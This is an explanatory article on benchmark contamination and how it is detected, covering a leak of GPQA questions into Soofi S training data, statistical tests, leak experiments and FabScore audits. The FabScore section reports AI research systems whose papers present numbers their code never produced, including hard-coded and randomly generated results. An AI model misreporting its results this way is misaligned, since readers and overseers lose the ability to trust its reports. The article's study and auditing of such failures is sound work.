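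The team had tested the model repeatedly during the second phase and seen nothing unusual. GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4% (64 to 86 correct answers out of 198), with no jump when the contaminated data came in. Over the same period, the coding test HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and the science and mathematics part of MMLU by 9.0. Droste and colleagues conclude that paraphrased questions, diluted in much other text, can inflate a score slowly enough to look like ordinary learning. They add that they never considered this monitoring a defence against contamination. The team would have to repeat the second phase without the GPQA questions to find out how many of the 22 additional correct answers came from the leak.

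A wider audit found the same mistake with three more benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. The team had not reported scores on any of them, but it disclosed the problem so that others wouldn't take high scores on them as evidence of ability. It removed GPQA from all its tables and withdrew a group of benchmarks it had described as held-out, because GPQA was among them. It then recalculated the averages for all 16 models in the comparison.

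Soofi S's English average rose from 70.1 in the first version to 77.3. Removing a hard test raises every model's average, so the change doesn't measure the effect of the leak. The consortium says the ranking stayed the same.

The team now checks each training split against a list based on the benchmark's original publication, which addresses the cause of the leak. It also now searches the final training data for strings that match its test questions. That search would probably have missed this leak, because the GPQA questions were paraphrased or in German.

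Ellamind, a company in the consortium, also tested Soofi S on its own withheld questions, and The Decoder reports that this confirmed the results. The model can't have memorised those questions, so the test is useful evidence that its overall standing doesn't depend on leaked questions. However, two of the model's 11 core developers work at Ellamind, so the test isn't an independent reproduction. The team also released about 152,000 individual results for others to check.

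Nicolas Flores-Herr of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, one of the participants, sees the incident as proof that openness works. That seems right for discovering mistakes. Any developer who selects splits by name could make the same mistake with the same file. If the training data had been secret, outsiders could have looked for evidence of it only in the model's behaviour.

### Does the model recognise the order of the questions?

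Most leading developers keep their training data secret. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2024) looks for contamination without access to that data, using the order of the questions in a benchmark file. If that order is arbitrary (in statistical terms, the questions are exchangeable), a model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. A model that has memorised the file may do so.

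The basic test has three steps:

1. Join the questions in their published order and add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word or part of a word.
2. Shuffle the questions and repeat the calculation, for example 99 times.
3. Count the shuffled orders that are at least as probable as the published one. The p-value is (1 + that count) / (1 + the number of shuffles).

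If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than each of 99 shuffled orders, the p-value is 0.01. A model that had never seen the file would produce this result at most 1% of the time. For a long benchmark, investigators can divide the file into blocks, run the same comparison on each block and combine the results.

The false-positive rate follows from the shuffling, so the test needs no comparison model or clean questions. But it can produce false positives if the owners sorted the questions, for example by subject or difficulty, because a model may assign a higher probability to a sensible order even if that order wasn't in its training data. The test can also miss a lot of contamination, since it works only if the training data contains long stretches of the file in the original order. A developer who shuffles the questions, or trains on copies scattered across the web,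 leaves little to detect. The test would probably have missed the paraphrased questions that the Soofi S developers mixed into a large pool of other text.

### Tests for single texts

Membership tests try to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest one uses the model's loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each word. A low loss means the model predicted the text well. But some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them, so other tests try to correct for this. One divides the loss by the size of the text after ordinary file compression. Another compares the loss on the text with the loss on slightly altered copies.

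Min-K%, by Shi and colleagues, uses only the words to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. New text usually contains a few very improbable words, while text from the training data should contain fewer. For a question of 100 words and K = 20, the test averages the logarithms of the 20 lowest probabilities. A high average suggests that the model was trained on the text.

These scores are noisy, and many apparent successes came from comparing dissimilar texts. If the seen texts are older than the unseen ones, or come from other websites, a test can appear to detect training when it only detects the difference in content. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) checked for this in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* with a classifier that had access to the texts but not the model. In six of their early comparisons, it distinguished seen from unseen texts with an AUROC of 0.95.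 Anand (2026) reports in *How Much Is Left Matters* that earlier research found membership tests do little better than guessing once researchers remove such differences.

### Dataset inference

A weak signal for each text may add up to a clear one over a whole dataset. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods that use this idea:

- LLM Dataset Inference calculates several membership scores for the suspect texts and for similar texts that the model has not seen. It learns how to combine the scores on one part of the data, then uses a t-test on the rest to check whether the suspect texts look more familiar.
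- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for cases in which no unseen texts are available. A small language model writes new endings for some of the suspect texts, and these serve as the comparison. Because invented endings may simply read differently, the method tests whether membership scores help to tell the two apart beyond what a classifier can learn from the text alone.
- CoDeC puts another example from the same dataset in front of each text. This usually helps a model predict new material but can make it less confident about material it has memorised. The contamination score is the share of texts for which the extra example lowers the model's confidence. A score above 80% counts as contaminated, and one below 60% as clean.

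Zarzecki and colleagues ran 335 audits on 25 models. They knew enough about the models' training data to check the results, and only 201 (60%) were correct.

The first set of audits used 2,000 documents from each of four parts of the Pile, and four sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. Each part has a training split and a test split that Pythia never saw. Each method therefore faced 32 audits, and the correct answer was "seen" in half and "unseen" in the other half. LLM Dataset Inference got 28 right. Its four errors were all on one collection of web pages, where it failed to detect training in any of the models. CoDeC flagged everything as seen, so it got 16 right. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference got only 12 right, fewer than if it had always given the same answer. Its small language model had too little text to learn to write realistic endings.

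The other 239 audits, on models that had been trained further after the first stage, included benchmarks in mathematics, medicine and Polish. Almost the same share were correct, 145 in all. In these audits, LLM Dataset Inference could wrongly indicate training because of ordinary differences between a benchmark's practice questions and its test questions. CoDeC gave similar scores to both, which is a serious weakness in a benchmark audit because training on practice questions is usually allowed.

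The overall figure of 60% depends on the mix of audits, so it is a poor guide to a test's accuracy in a particular case. But the best method worked under conditions that are rare in practice. LLM Dataset Inference used 250 texts of each kind to learn how to combine the scores and at least 1,000 texts for the final test. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, and nobody has published another thousand of the same kind that a given model was certainly not trained on.

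### Asking the model to finish the question

A more intuitive test gives the model the first part of a question and checks whether it can write the rest. In a result Anand mentions, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, but for almost none of the problems published after its training.

A model can also guess an ending. Anand measured how often this happens by testing seven open models on MATH-500, the suspect benchmark, and on a control set of 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, though three may have seen those from 2025. Anand used two rules to flag completions. One required a completion to match the rest of the text exactly. The other used a threshold of 0.75 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of one text appears in another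 in the same order.

Problems with fewer missing words were flagged much more often. With the first 60% of the text provided, the ROUGE-L rule flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of problems with eight or fewer words missing, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing. Across the seven models, 49% to 73% of flags came from endings of eight words or fewer.

The table gives the false-positive rates on the AIME problems, averaged over the models.

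| Part of the problem shown | Exact match | ROUGE-L of 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 13.1% |

Even exact matches are unreliable when 80% of the text is shown. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all the model has left to complete. On the 2026 problems alone, exact match still flagged 6.2%. Wu and colleagues' figure used exact match at 60%, where Anand found no false positives, so this criticism does not apply to it.

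Before the main experiment, Anand registered a prediction that stock phrases, meaning phrases common to many problems, would explain at least 30% of the flags. They explained only 21%. More often, the first part of a problem determined its ending, for instance because the last words named a quantity that the text had already defined.

If a problem's ending is easy to guess, other models should be able to guess it too. Anand therefore counted a flag only if models from other families did badly at completing the same problem (a median ROUGE-L below 0.5). This cut the flag rate from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The remaining signal was specific to the Qwen2.5 models and persisted whether they were given 40%, 60% or 80% of the text. The method would miss contamination shared by all the families, which is possible for a popular benchmark.

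The test also seems to miss models that inherit contamination. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by further training Qwen2.5-Math models, including the one that could complete over half of MATH-500. Yet after the correction for guessable endings, the flag rates for the R1-Distill models were between 0.2% and 3.4%. The extra training may have made the models forget the exact wording of the questions without removing the benefit to their scores. Anand cautions that these low rates are consistent with a false negative but don't prove one, since nobody has measured how much of the benefit remains.

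Similar problems affect other tests of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Anand summarises experiments by Wang and colleagues in which a short stage of reinforcement learning hid contamination from earlier fine-tuning. Detectors did about as well as guessing when the contamination came from training a reasoning model on worked solutions. Developers now use reinforcement learning on most leading models, so the older results on models like Pythia may overstate how well detection works.

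### How much contamination a test can detect

If a test finds nothing, the benchmark may be clean or the test may be too weak. Shihab and colleagues worked out how to tell these apart. Suppose that a share α of the benchmark items were in the training data. Each item gives some measurement, such as a Min-K% score, which follows the distribution P₁ for seen items and P₀ for clean ones. A randomly chosen item then follows the mixture

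Q = (1 − α)P₀ + αP₁.

The separability ρ measures how different the two distributions are. With p₀ and p₁ as their densities, ρ² is the average of (p₁/p₀ − 1)² over clean items. It is zero if seeing an item leaves no trace in the measurement. For an audit of m items, power depends on the product

α × ρ × √m.

If this product is close to zero, no test based on that measurement can detect contamination more often than it raises false alarms. Because of the square root, an audit needs four times as many items to keep the same power if the share of exposed items halves.

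In practice an auditor doesn't know ρ, but can estimate the efficacy e of a particular score, which is never larger than ρ. It is the difference between the average scores of seen and clean items, divided by the standard deviation among clean items. For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the smallest detectable share is approximately

α = 2.486 / (e × √m).

The 2.486 is the sum of two normal-distribution values, 1.645 for the false-positive rate and about 0.84 for the power. With an efficacy of 0.5 and GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the formula gives 35%, or about 70 questions. The table shows other cases.

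| Efficacy | 198 items | 500 items | 1,319 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88% | 56% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 22% | 14% |
| 1.0 | 18% | 11% | 7% |

These figures assume that the auditor knows the average score of clean items almost exactly. If the auditor has to estimate it from 250 clean items, the 35% rises to 47%. But if a developer trained on all 198 questions, an efficacy of about 0.18 would be enough.

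Shihab and colleagues also prove an upper limit on power that doesn't depend on the normal approximation. With 10% of 198 questions exposed and a separability of 0.5, no test with a 5% false-positive rate can have more than about 45% power. The approximate formula gives an average-score test only 17% power. A negative result in such a case would be very weak evidence that no questions were exposed.

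To measure the signal from different kinds of exposure, the researchers further trained a small Pythia model on four copies of each of 200 SQuAD items. They compared it with a model that had the same extra training without those items, and repeated the experiment five times. The difference in loss between exposed and unexposed items, in units comparable to efficacy, was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with shuffled words. For answers without questions, it was indistinguishable from zero. Paraphrases therefore left a measurable trace, even though a string search would miss them. But the signal should be weaker when the four copies are mixed in among trillions of other words than when they appear in a short final stretch of training.

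The formula for the smallest detectable share is only a rough guide, and the researchers found it unreliable for small audits. They used it to calculate how many items would give 80% power in nine cases, each with seen and unseen texts from the same source. The actual power was lower in all nine, between 1% and 74%, and the typical audit needed about 1.7 times as many items as calculated. In three earlier trials, the signal was so strong that the calculated number was only eight to 42 items, and the actual power was between 56% and 67%. For the larger audits in the experiment with exact SQuAD copies, the calculated number was 208 to 371 items, and the researchers reached 80% power with 256 or 512, the next sizes they tried. The 35% for GPQA Diamond could therefore be somewhat too low, though it is probably not off by a large factor.

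Simulating the planned test on items known to be in or absent from the training data gave better results than the formula. In eight of the nine cases, audits of the recommended size had between 78.5% and 92% power. In the ninth, the simulation found no adequate size, while the 22 items suggested by the formula gave 1% power.

Both approaches need examples the model is known to have seen and comparable ones it has not. An outsider studying a closed model usually has neither, so the efficacy is unknown. The table can still show how strong the signal would have to be for a negative result to be informative.

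### Markers planted before release

Benchmark owners can avoid the search for clean comparison texts by hiding a marker in their files that no model could guess. The oldest such marker is the canary string, a long random sequence of characters. Developers who want to keep the benchmark out of their training data can delete every document that contains the string, and outsiders can check whether a model can complete it. A model that reproduces a string of 32 random characters was almost certainly trained on text containing it, but that text may have been a document about the benchmark that didn't include the questions.

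The canary string is also easy to lose. GPQA's files include one, but in a separate column from the questions, so a program that copies and paraphrases only the questions, as the one for Soofi S apparently did, loses it.

A benchmark's owner can put a watermark in the wording of the questions. Before publication, the owner has a language model rewrite them with a slight preference for certain words, using a secret key that selects a new set of words at each point in the text. A model that trains on these questions picks up some of the preference. The owner can then use the key to test whether the model favours the selected words more often than expected by chance. Rewriting can introduce errors, so someone has to check that every question still has the same answer. If a developer paraphrases the questions again, the watermark weakens.

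DyePack, named after the dye that banks hide among banknotes, uses fake items. The owner adds questions that contain unusual trigger phrases and picks the "correct" answer for each trigger at random. A model that has trained on the file learns to give that answer whenever the trigger appears. Suppose there are eight triggers and ten possible answers. A model that has never seen the file has a one in ten chance of matching each trigger's answer, so the probability of matching at least seven of the eight is

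8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ ≈ 0.00000073,

or about one in 1.4 million. The owner can calculate this without any clean control. But a developer who inspects the file may notice the strange questions and delete them, and a model that learned real questions from a website won't know the triggers.

The methods differ greatly in the access they require.

| Method | Access to the model | What else the investigator needs |
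|---|---|---|
| Question order | Probabilities for any supplied text | The published file, in an arbitrary order |
| Min-K% and similar scores | Probabilities for any supplied text | Comparable text that the model has not seen |
| LLM Dataset Inference | Probabilities for any supplied text | A large set of comparable unseen texts |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Probabilities for any supplied text | Enough text to train a small language model |
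| CoDeC | Probabilities for any supplied text | Other items from the same dataset |
| Partial prompts | Continuations of raw text | Similar questions newer than the model |
| Canary string | Continuations of text | A canary string in the published files |
| Watermark | Usually probabilities | The secret key, and rewritten questions |
| DyePack | Answers only | Fake items added before publication |

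Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate the probabilities, but many companies' interfaces don't provide them for text the user supplies, which rules out the first five methods. Partial prompts are also harder to use, because Anand gave the models raw text, while a chat service presents everything as part of a conversation. For many closed models this leaves canary strings and planted questions, and the owners of an existing benchmark can't add those to copies developers have already downloaded. An investigator who can only ask questions and read the answers may do better to compare the model's scores on public and newly written questions.

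## Comparing scores on public and fresh questions

Comparing a model's scores on public and newly written questions gives an estimate of how much the public score is inflated, but it doesn't establish whether the model saw the test.

Exposure to benchmark questions and inflated scores don't always go together. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, found that the open Llemma models did about as well on new problems as on GSM8K, although a few GSM8K questions were in their training data. Selective reporting can also inflate a score even if no questions leaked. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, therefore define contamination by its effect, calling a model contaminated if it scores higher on a benchmark than its results on similar questions would predict. "Inflation" is a clearer word for this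 because it doesn't specify the cause.

The comparison can use new questions of the same kind, a different benchmark, or rewordings of the original questions.

| Compared with the public questions | What a gap suggests | Innocent causes of a gap | Inflation it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind | The model depends on the published questions | The new questions are harder | Gains that extend to all questions of that kind |
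| A different benchmark, relative to other models | The model's skill is narrower than its score implies | The benchmarks differ in format or content | Inflation that the other models share |
| The same questions, reworded | The model depends on the published wording | The rewording made the questions harder | Gains that carry over to the rewording |

### New questions of the same kind

Zhang and colleagues commissioned 1,205 school mathematics problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K. Writers saw three GSM8K problems and, without help from AI, wrote new ones that took a set number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. The researchers discarded any problem for which the answers differed, and kept the set private.

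A lower score on GSM1k would mean little if its problems were harder than GSM8K's. The researchers therefore asked 19 people to find the one GSM1k problem in sets of five, where the other four came from GSM8K. They chose correctly 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In a second check, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. With so few people, that check could easily miss a small difference in difficulty. The model scores are more reassuring, because many models scored about the same on both sets and several Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k.

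The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size, while leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. If a model gets 70% right on both sets, the difference between its scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so an 8-point drop is well beyond chance but a 2-point drop in a single model isn't. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so an inflated score didn't mean that a model lacked the skill.

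Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger score drops on the fresh questions, which suggests some memorisation, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the largest drops came from Math-Shepherd, which assigned the text a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned GSM8K's solution steps indirectly from AI-generated training data. They also mention that developers may collect training data that resembles a benchmark. A gap between scores on well-matched public and fresh questions is therefore evidence that the public score is inflated, but it doesn't show that the test questions leaked. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since leading models scored above 95% on GSM8K by June 2024.

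Inflated scores can also go undetected on new questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues tested this on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They wrote four altered versions of each question in one half of the benchmark and mixed these 500 texts with 9,500 ordinary training examples. This proportion imitates the rate at which they had found natural semantic duplicates of MBPP tasks in their search of the Olmo 3 training data.

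After ten passes through the data, three models scored 13 to 17 points higher on the duplicated half than the same models trained without the duplicates. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half, whose questions had no duplicates. A comparison between the two halves would therefore reveal only 3 to 6 points of the inflation. (In Olmo 3's case, part of the gain on the second half arose because the clean model got worse during training.)

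### Standing on a second benchmark

These gains mostly didn't extend to a related benchmark, so a different test of the same skill might expose them. Two benchmarks are rarely equally hard, however, so their raw scores aren't comparable. ConStat uses other models to convert one score into the other:

1. Run about 20 reference models on both benchmarks.
2. Fit a curve, H, that converts a score on the second benchmark into the expected score on the first. A model at the 70th percentile on one should be at the 70th percentile on the other.
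3. Run the suspect model on both and calculate the inflation, δ = actual score − H(score on the second benchmark).
4. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the models and questions to get a confidence bound and a p-value.

Suppose a model scores 60% on the second benchmark, and the curve converts this to 37% on the first. If the model actually scores 72% on the first benchmark, the estimated inflation is 35 points.

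The second benchmark can also be a reworded version of the first or a set of new AI-written questions. Dekoninck and colleagues tested both kinds on models they had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. With new questions, ConStat detected 60 of 61 such models. With rewordings, it detected 41 of the 46 that had trained on the original wording. Among public models, it estimated that GSM8K scores were about 8 points too high for Mistral 7B and about 9 points too high for three top models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The excess for those three could come from selection among thousands of entries rather than from leaked questions.

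Phi-2 had the largest gap, scoring 36 points higher on GSM8K than its results on MathQA, another mathematics test, would predict. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect a more innocent cause, the difference in test format. GSM8K lets a model write out its working, while their version of MathQA required an immediate choice between options. They think this held back the Phi models, whose training focused on reasoning. The method also misses inflation that all the reference models share, because the curve treats it as normal.

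### Rewording the same questions

Rewording a question keeps the skill and the answer format the same, but it can change the difficulty. On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most plausible ending to a passage, Xiao and Cheng found that clean models (those not trained on the test) scored about 21 points lower on reworded questions than on the originals. That gap was as large as the gap for models that had trained on the test. Xiao and Cheng corrected for this by subtracting a clean version's gap from that of the model being checked, but outsiders rarely have a clean version of a closed model.

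Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, estimate the effect of rewording from private questions instead. Their method, published in September 2026, has five steps.

**Matched forms.** The auditor draws a random sample of public questions and gets two fresh versions of each. The fresh versions keep the numbers, facts and answer but change the names and wording. In one study, a language model wrote the fresh versions and a script checked that the numbers and answers were unchanged.

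**The difference for each item.** The model answers all three versions. For question i, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the difference is

Dᵢ = (mark on the public version) − (average mark on the fresh versions).

If a model answers the public version of a question and one of its two fresh versions correctly, the difference Dᵢ is 0.5. The public-form advantage is the average of Dᵢ over the sample.

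The auditor writes a **private control bank** of questions that have never been public and rewords them in the same way as the public questions. No model can have memorised the control questions, so a gap between scores on their original and reworded versions shows the effect of rewording alone.

Rewording may affect the benchmark and the control bank differently. The auditor therefore assumes a maximum difference between the two effects, called the transport radius (ρ). Opoku and Banahene use 2 points as their main value and also report results for radii from 0 to 10. The auditor can't determine from the data which radius is right.

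**The interval.** If the public-form advantage lies between L and U, and the gap in the control bank lies between L_C and U_C, then the part due to exposure lies between

L − U_C − ρ and U − L_C + ρ.

For Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, the public-form advantage was 1.8 points and the control gap was 0.8, a difference of 1 point. Sampling error in both figures, plus the radius, widens the interval for that difference to about −11 to +13 points. An auditor may claim an exposure-consistent advantage only if this interval and the interval for the raw advantage both exclude zero, so this result doesn't support the claim.

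### The audit of five open models

Opoku and Banahene audited two Qwen2.5 models, Phi-3-mini, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-2-7B on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They fixed the rules in advance. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark showed an advantage on the public form that was consistent with exposure. The public-form advantages ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and every interval included zero.

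The length limit in the first GSM8K run cut off up to 41% of a model's answers, which could have hidden an advantage. With a longer limit, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the public questions rose from 71% to 93%, but the comparison still showed no advantage for any of the five models.

A second detector, which compares the model's confidence on public and fresh versions of the questions, flagged one of the ten combinations. Phi-3-mini was more confident on the published ARC wording (p = 0.017), although it didn't answer more questions correctly with that wording. Across ten independent comparisons, chance would produce at least one p-value that low about one time in six.

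The audit could also have missed a large advantage. When Opoku and Banahene planted a 10-point advantage in simulated data, their full rule flagged it in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits. The interval for the raw advantage excluded zero in 96% and 100% of those audits, but that interval can't separate inflation from the effect of rewording. The control banks had only 60 and 40 questions, which made the final intervals very wide. Even with 800 audited questions and 200 control questions, the rule would flag a 10-point advantage on GSM8K only 58% of the time.

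### What rewording can't reveal

As a positive control, Opoku and Banahene then leaked questions to models on purpose and ran the same comparison. They fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 examples that included the original wording of 100 GSM8K questions from the audit. They used the other 100 audited questions to measure how fine-tuning changed performance in general. They calculated the effect of the leak as the change on the leaked questions minus the change on the others. They repeated the training four times for each model.

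| Model | Gain on the leaked wording | Gain on unseen paraphrases | Visible to a rewording test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 points | 15.4 points | 8.9 points |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

On average, 76% of the gain (95% interval 50% to 113%) carried over to paraphrases the models had never seen. A share above 100% means that scores rose more on the paraphrases than on the leaked wording, as they did for StableLM. A rewording test of that model would have wrongly suggested that the questions had not leaked.

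On ARC, the audit reworded the questions but left the answer options unchanged. When Opoku and Banahene leaked questions with their correct answers to StableLM, it gained 49 points on the public versions and 51 on the reworded ones. The audit would have missed the leak completely because the memorised answer was still among the options. After Opoku and Banahene reworded the options too, about 20 points of the gain remained.

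The same limit applies to every test that compares original questions with rewordings. The test subtracts one score from the other, so any gain that a leak adds to both cancels out. A larger sample makes the difference more precise but doesn't recover that gain. Investigators also can't estimate the full gain by multiplying the visible gap by a standard factor, because the share that carried over to the rewordings ranged from about a third in SmolLM2 to more than the whole gain in StableLM. The models were small and the leak was concentrated in a short period of training, so the 76% may not apply to questions that a large model met somewhere in its pretraining data.

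Rewording tests work even less well if the leaked text was itself a paraphrase, as in the Soofi S case. After correcting for difficulty, Xiao and Cheng found that models trained on paraphrased questions scored 9 points lower on the originals than on the paraphrases. Comparing the paraphrases with new AI-written questions revealed the leak, with a gap of 33 points.

This also weakens the evidence that contamination rarely changes rankings. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on original and reworded questions, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997. If most of a leak's effect survives rewording, leaks could have distorted both rankings and still left them that similar. Xiao and Cheng's ranking on new questions is a better check. Its correlation with the original ranking was 0.972 overall, but only 0.86 on HellaSwag.

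### Planting test questions at known doses

Experiments with planted questions also show how score inflation depends on the number of copies and on when the model sees them. For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (January 2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The models had to write full solutions to its 5,000 competition problems.

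With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of clean models, but at about 100 copies they jumped to near the maximum. That many copies would make up a very large share of the training data, about 2% for the largest model and 21% for the smallest.

The gains disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, and scores fell to 0.04% or less. This looks like the opposite of the CleanScore result. A likely reason is that these models, with at most 344 million parameters, could hardly do mathematics and had only memorised text to rely on. The CleanScore models could already solve many GSM8K problems, so they could apply what they learned from a leaked solution to a new wording. They are probably closer to the models developers make claims about.

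Schaeffer and colleagues also found that models reproduced memorised solutions less reliably at a higher sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each word more random. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about two for models with little or no contamination. The effect was largest for long solutions, since a single wrong word can lead the model away from the memorised text. Comparing scores at two temperatures might therefore help reveal memorisation, but these results don't establish that the method works on larger models.

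Further training can reduce the effect of leaked test questions on a model's scores. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters and repeated some test questions up to 144 times. Minor contamination raised scores when the models were trained on a compute-optimal amount of data, roughly 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. With more than five times as much data, the models could forget even questions repeated 144 times. A replication in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) still found a statistically significant effect at 144 repetitions after a similar amount of further training, so the effect of such heavy contamination may not disappear entirely.

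Far fewer copies are enough during fine-tuning, which comes near the end of training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after fine-tuning on 15,000 ordinary examples alone. Qwen2.5-7B reached 61.2% when fine-tuned on 1.2 million ordinary examples without the benchmarks, so a contaminated model can score lower than a clean one with better training.

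Leaked questions in these experiments may happen to be easier than the others. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, avoids this problem by measuring the effect on the same question with and without the leak. Each of the 2,048 programming tasks has a missing part with four possible values. Only a private fact determines which value is correct, so a model without that fact can only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model, one on the facts for half of the tasks and the other on the facts for the rest, so exactly one version saw the fact for each task.

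Across two models and two programming languages, the leak raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from a baseline of about 25%. The gain was 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks and 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh also renamed the data fields. Comparing scores on the original and reworded tasks would therefore have revealed almost none of the effect, partly because every version of a task contains the same code word linked to the private fact. Singh tested only 32 copies of each training record, so the experiment can't show how the gain grows with repetition. It also can't show how much a leak helps on questions that a model could partly solve by itself.

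### How to report a null result

Shihab and colleagues argue that a negative contamination result can be interpreted only alongside the audit's power and the checks on its assumptions. A report comparing scores should state which kind of fresh questions the auditor used, because each kind misses different inflation. It should give the estimated gap with its interval, not just say that the gap was not significant, and the probability that the auditor's actual decision rule would have flagged an advantage of a stated size. The actual rule matters because CleanScore's raw interval detected a 10-point advantage nearly every time, but its full rule almost never did.

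Auditors should also check for cut-off answers and test the method on a model with a known leak. The leak has to match the way the benchmark is scored. Opoku and Banahene's first ARC attempt failed because they leaked the letter of the correct option, but their scoring method used the text of the options. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points, so the attempt did not show whether the audit could detect contamination.

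"Phi-3-mini is not contaminated on GSM8K" would be the wrong conclusion from the CleanScore audit. An accurate report could say:

Phi-3-mini scored 1.8 points higher on the published wording of 200 GSM8K questions than on reworded versions (95% interval −1.7 to 5.3). Rewording can itself change scores, and after allowing for this, the advantage due to exposure could be between −11 and +13 points. In simulations across the five audited models, the decision rule detected a 10-point advantage about 5% of the time. The audit does not measure gains that carry over to reworded questions.

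## Checking claims against code and run logs

A university that investigates a suspect paper can demand the raw data behind it. Raw data give a fabricator much more to get right than a table of averages, and Carlisle caught more false trials with access to data on individual patients. For a benchmark claim, the raw data are the code and the per-item records. An auditor who has both can trace a published number back to its source:

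1. Recalculate the score from the stored marks.
2. Run the grader again on the stored answers, in case someone edited the marks.
3. Read the transcripts to see how the model got its answers.
4. Compare the code and settings with the setup the developer described.

Someone could also invent the stored answers, so outsiders may want to re-run the model on a random sample of the questions. Readers of a benchmark claim can usually only ask for data, whereas universities can compel their staff to hand it over.

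### FabScore

Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, automated this kind of check for research papers that come with code. The classifiers for fabricated papers judge what a table looks like, but FabScore compares each number with the code that should have produced it. A coding agent, meaning an AI model that can read files and run commands, does the work in four stages:

1. **Extraction.** The agent lists every numerical result in the tables and results sections, and every figure label, as a separate claim.
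2. **Static analysis.** It reads the code and any saved logs without running anything. This settles some claims, for example when a log contains a different number.
3. **Execution.** It runs the experiments behind the claims that are still open.
4. **Verdict.** It assigns each claim to one of six categories.

Chen and colleagues applied this method to 144 AI-written papers containing 6,978 claims. Three automated research systems produced 90 of the papers, and the other 54 were submissions to a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author.

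| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code or its output supports the claim | 50.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the paper's | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code doesn't carry out the described procedure | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The code or its logs give a different number | 3.0% |
| No code files | The agent can't find the relevant code | 28.8%, together with the next row |
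| Insufficient evidence | The code exists but doesn't settle the question | (see above) |

If a claim has several faults, the agent records the earliest one, in the order data, experiment, result.

The three kinds of fabrication add up to 21.2% of claims. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5% that came from a random number generator centred on 0.85. Another reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but the difference in the saved results was 2.2 points. But Chen and colleagues count any mismatch between paper and code as fabrication, including honest bugs. Wrongly coded formulas or metrics made up 24% of the experiment category, while simulated or hard-coded values made up 45%. Only the simulated or hard-coded values clearly fit the narrower meaning of fabrication, which is a score that no run produced.

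Mismatches appeared in 0.4% of the claims from FARS, the newest system, and in more than half of those from MLR-Agent. At the conference, 16 of 27 accepted papers and 22 of 27 rejected ones had at least one mismatch, a difference that chance could explain. AI reviewers, who mostly looked for contradictions within the text, had raised concerns about only 142 of the 1,027 claims that FabScore flagged in these submissions.

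Six AI researchers checked the flags in 30 papers to measure precision, the share of flags that are correct. Two people checked each flag. They confirmed 142 of 144 flags (98.6%) when the coding agent was Claude Code, and 270 of 337 (80.1%) when it was Codex. The researchers could see FabScore's explanations, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

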